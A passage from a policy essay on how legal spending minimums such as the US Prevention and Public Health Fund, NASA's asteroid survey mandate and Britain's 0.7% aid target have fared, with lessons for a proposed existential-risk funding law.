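Congress created the Prevention and Public Health Fund in 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare). Supporters wanted money for prevention that didn't depend on yearly spending bills, and the American Public Health Association says the fund's mandatory status was meant to protect it from cuts in that process. Under the law, sums are "hereby authorized to be appropriated, and appropriated," as reproduced in LegalFix's *Prevention and Public Health Fund*. This wording is stronger than that of FEMA's 2006 authorization because the law itself provides the money.

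Of the four laws, this one works most like the Catastrophe Prevention Act, but on a much smaller scale. Congress promised $500 million for 2010, rising to $2 billion a year from 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2024) lists five later laws that changed these amounts. The table shows some of the results, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Promised in 2010 | After later changes |
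|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 500 | 500 |
| 2013 | 1,250 | 1,000 |
| 2015 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 2018 | 2,000 | 900 |
| 2022 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 2024 | 2,000 | 1,300 |
| 2026 | 2,000 | 1,525 |
| 2028 | 2,000 | 1,725 |

Automatic across-the-board budget cuts, known as sequestration, took a further $671 million from the fund through 2023. By then the fund had paid out $12.3 billion, about 53% of the $23 billion that the 2010 law had set for those years.

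Congress has repeatedly postponed the full $2 billion without openly abandoning it, as present bias would predict. After the 2012 change, the fund was due to reach that level in 2022, and another change in 2016 moved the date to 2025. Under current law, the fund won't reach it until after 2029.

Most of the laws that reduced the fund did so to pay for something else. Congress's budget rules usually count a cut to money already promised for future years as a saving, which can offset the cost of a new program. This makes a permanent fund a convenient source of money. Congress would be even more tempted to repeal the Catastrophe Prevention Act, because repeal would appear to save $700 billion over ten years.

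In 2013 the Secretary of Health and Human Services also moved $454 million, almost half of that year's total, to efforts to help people enroll in health insurance. The department argued, correctly, that insured people get more preventive care, but both supporters and opponents of the fund objected. Since 2014 Congress has specified where the money goes in its annual spending laws and has prohibited further transfers. This returned decisions about the money to the yearly process that supporters had wanted to escape.

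The fund may not have increased total spending on prevention. Most of its money has gone to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency. The Congressional Research Service found that the CDC's core funding, adjusted for inflation and excluding emergency money, did not exceed its 2010 level in any year through 2023. The fund supplied between 7.3% and 12.7% of that core funding from 2011 on, so Congress may have given the agency less through ordinary appropriations.

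The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) reports, for example, that in the 2026 budget the CDC's share of the fund rose by $212 million while its total core funding fell by $21 million. Its other core funding must therefore have fallen by about $233 million.

The fund may still have achieved something. Congress might have cut the CDC's ordinary funding anyway, in which case the agency would have had even less without the fund. Some programs, such as a block grant for state health departments, depended entirely on the fund in 2023. It has also survived repeated attempts to repeal it. But it almost certainly added less than $12.3 billion to spending on prevention.

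National pollsters don't seem to have asked much about the fund itself. The closest evidence is the pandemic survey in which 66% of Americans supported federal spending on preparedness, but its questions didn't cover automatic funding.

### The asteroid survey

In the NASA Authorization Act of 2005, Congress told NASA to find, track and study near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across, with a goal of cataloging 90% of them by the end of 2020. The law does not guarantee a sum of money for this work or set a penalty for missing the deadline.

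NASA told Congress in 2007 that its budget didn't allow it to start a new program to meet the goal. *Defending Planet Earth* (National Research Council, 2010) found that the administration hadn't requested new money for the goal and Congress hadn't provided any. NASA's spending on near-Earth objects rose from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014, but by then the agency's inspector general expected it to miss the deadline by a wide margin.

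NASA missed the deadline. Astronomers estimate that about 25,000 of these objects exist, and by 2025 they had found a little under half. NASA is building an infrared space telescope called NEO Surveyor to find most of the rest. In 2022 it proposed delaying the mission by about two years, partly to pay for other projects. Launch is planned for 2027 or 2028, and the survey will then take roughly a decade, so NASA will probably reach the goal almost 20 years late.

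This is hard to blame on the public. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans said monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, a larger share than said the same about sending people to the Moon or Mars. But, as in most priority polls, Pew didn't ask about a budget.

The missed deadline matters less for extinction risk than it might seem, because an object 140 meters across could destroy a city or devastate a region but couldn't end humanity. Much larger asteroids could, and NASA has found more than 95% of those at least a kilometer across. It adopted the goal of finding them in 1998, after pressure from Congress. That search was much cheaper because large objects are easier to see. An agency can therefore fulfill a duty without guaranteed money if the work is cheap enough to fit into its normal budget. Stopping an engineered pandemic would cost too much to be funded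 that way.

The asteroid goal has an advantage over a spending floor, because NASA can't meet it by wasting money. Anyone can check how many objects astronomers have found. Few existential risks can be counted this way. Nobody knows how many dangerous viruses terrorists might design, or what it would mean to have dealt with 90% of them.

### Which minimums lasted

The four laws failed or survived for different reasons, and the table compares them.

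| Law | Requirement | Latest result | How a government can go below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK aid | 0.7% of GNI | 0.43% in 2025 | Ministers explain the shortfall to Parliament |
| Polish defense | 3% of GDP | 4.2% in 2024, including borrowing outside the budget | Parliament amends the law |
| US prevention fund | $2 billion a year from 2015, as first enacted | $1.525 billion for 2026, before automatic cuts | Congress passes a new law |
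| US asteroid survey | 90% of objects by the end of 2020 | Under half by 2025 | NASA misses the goal |

The prevention fund offers the best evidence that legal form matters. Its funding continued for more than 15 years without strong public interest, and every change in the amount required a new law. An ordinary program would have needed a new appropriation every year. In Britain, ministers made much larger cuts without amending the statute. Poland's floor looks the strongest in the table, but it is untested because no Polish government has yet wanted to go below it.

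None of these cases is an experiment, so we can't observe Britain without its aid law or Poland without its defense law. The comparison is good evidence of what a legal text allows governments to do, but weaker evidence of how much spending the text caused.

### Counting other spending toward the target

A government can also meet a spending floor by changing what counts. International rules let donors report some of the cost of housing and feeding refugees as aid during their first year in the country. Britain reported £628 million of such costs in 2020 and £4.3 billion in 2023. The table shows how much these costs change the aid figures. For 2020, 2023 and 2024, the values without refugee costs are calculated from the share of the total that those costs made up.

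| Year | Aid as a share of GNI | Without refugee costs in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.70% | 0.67% |
| 2022 | 0.51% | 0.36% |
| 2023 | 0.58% | 0.42% |
| 2024 | 0.50% | 0.40% |
| 2025 | 0.43% | 0.35% |
| 2027 (planned) | 0.30% | 0.24% |

The causes of the rise included refugees arriving from Afghanistan and Ukraine and a large backlog of asylum claims. But ICAI found that the Home Office's unlimited access to the aid budget weakened its incentive to move people out of expensive hotels, because most of the extra money came from programs abroad. Sweden avoided part of this problem by limiting refugee costs to 8% of its aid budget. The British government of the time rejected a similar limit.

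NATO's new target may encourage the same behavior. Italian politicians suggested in 2025 that a planned bridge to Sicily might count as a defense investment because troops could cross it. Such claims are hard to dismiss because the 1.5% is for a broad category, infrastructure and resilience.

The Catastrophe Prevention Act would be especially easy to satisfy by relabeling other spending, because reasonable people disagree about what reduces existential risk. The government could count the nuclear arsenal, ordinary flu vaccination, hospital construction and much of its cybersecurity budget. A narrow list of eligible programs would help prevent this, and so would a limit on each category, as in Sweden.

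Drafters would also need to stop Congress from using the new money to replace existing funding. The Congressional Research Service's *The ACA Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2017) reproduces a provision of this kind from the prevention fund's statute, under which the fund is supposed to increase spending over the 2008 level. But inflation makes that level easier to exceed every year. A better rule would adjust the level for inflation and require the new money to come on top of it. Congress could still repeal this rule, but it would have to do so openly.

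### Spending money because the law requires it

A fixed target can also cause waste. Britain doubled its aid budget between 2005 and 2013. In the years that followed, departments other than the main aid ministry took a growing share, and they often lacked the systems and staff to spend it well. The government also treated 0.7% as both a minimum and a maximum and tried to hit it to two decimal places, which meant landing within about £100 million of the target.

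National income isn't known until the year is almost over, so the aid ministry had to adjust its own spending at the end. In normal years it could do this with little disruption, by moving payments to organizations such as the World Bank to just before or just after 31 December. ICAI found that this generally worked well until 2020. As the economy shrank that year, the ministry cut about £2.5 billion from its plans because forecasts were pessimistic. The final reduction was only £1.43 billion, but by then the ministry had cut programs that it could have kept.

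In March 2026, ICAI's *Management of the official development assistance spending target 2021-25* recommended that the UK government stop treating any future target as both a floor and a ceiling, and give departments more predictable budgets over several years. The government accepted the first recommendation in April. It had already decided to give the Foreign Office, which now manages most aid, a fixed cash budget based on forecasts.

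Rules that make a budget easier to manage can also make it easier to cut. Since the change, the Foreign Office no longer has to make up the difference when other departments spend less aid than planned. Bond's *How UK ODA cuts were effectively more than doubled* (2026) argues that this made the real cut in 2025 at least £1.2 billion, more than twice the planned one. Bond's members campaign for more aid, but the problem it describes is real.

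The Catastrophe Prevention Act would probably waste more money than Britain's target did, at least at first. Britain had eight years to double its aid budget, while the Act would require its full $70 billion right away. Officials might approve weak projects in September to meet the minimum before the fiscal year ends. Congress could prevent some of this by letting agencies carry unspent money forward and by measuring compliance over five years instead of one. Agencies could then save $20 billion in a year with few good projects and spend it when a promising vaccine was ready for trials.

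### Should one legislature bind the next?

The democratic objection to a mandated budget is that people voting in 2040 should be able to set their own priorities. They may face a war or a depression, or know that one of today's dangers has disappeared. A fixed percentage can also stay in place after the reasons for it no longer hold. ICAI describes the economics behind the 0.7% target as outdated, because developing countries now save much more and receive far more private investment than they did in the 1960s. Governments kept the target as a sign of commitment, and they could end up keeping a 1% floor for existential risk for the same reason.

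Supporters of other good causes could also seek guaranteed spending. If ten groups each persuaded Congress to guarantee their program 5% of the budget, half of all spending would be outside the annual budget process, and the other programs would have to absorb every cut in a bad year. Each guarantee looks modest when voters consider it separately. Supporters of the Catastrophe Prevention Act therefore have to explain why extinction prevention needs special protection and, say, cancer research doesn't.

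The usual argument for fixing spending on existential risk in particular is that future people, unlike cancer patients, can't vote or lobby. Predictability is another reason to fix a budget. British officials told the Independent Commission for Aid Impact that uncertainty about the aid budget was almost as disruptive as the cuts. If unstable funding causes a laboratory to lose its best virologists, it can't quickly rehire them when a new virus appears.

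The case for a mandate seems strongest for work that takes many years and is costly to stop, as with disease surveillance, vaccine factories and telescopes. It is weaker for research on AI safety, where useful projects may change completely within two years and a fixed list could tie up money in outdated ones. It is also weak for problems that have an end point. The search for asteroids, for example, should cost less once astronomers finish their catalog.

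Later legislators can change an ordinary statute. This answers much of the objection that mandated budgets are undemocratic, but it also means supporters can't promise that the money will still be provided in 2040.

Britain's experience suggests also requiring a recorded vote before spending falls below the minimum. The government held its 2021 vote only after the Speaker of the House of Commons insisted that members should be able to decide the issue, and it won by just 35 votes. In 2025 the prime minister announced a much longer-lasting cut without proposing such a vote. Fox argues that ministers' statements would be a stronger check if a committee had to examine them and one or both houses had to approve them. She also thinks a government that has given up on the 0.7% target should amend or repeal the law, because leaving it in place lets everyone claim to support a commitment that isn't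 being kept.

### Money reserved for existential risk

No enacted law appears to reserve a budget specifically for existential risk. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 uses the term and requires assessments and plans, but it guarantees no money. The asteroid law covers a single danger and has no budget of its own. The prevention fund has paid for vaccines and disease laboratories, which could help in a severe pandemic, but it also pays for diabetes prevention and programs to help people stop smoking.

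The nearest proposal was probably in President Biden's fiscal 2023 budget, which requested about $88 billion in mandatory funding over five years to prepare for pandemics and other biological threats. That would have been about a quarter of the Catastrophe Prevention Act's yearly minimum and ended after the fifth year. Congress didn't enact it. In the pandemic survey from January 2023, 50% of Americans supported spending the same amount. The question didn't mention that the money would be mandatory, so even this poll doesn't show whether people wanted Congress to guarantee it.
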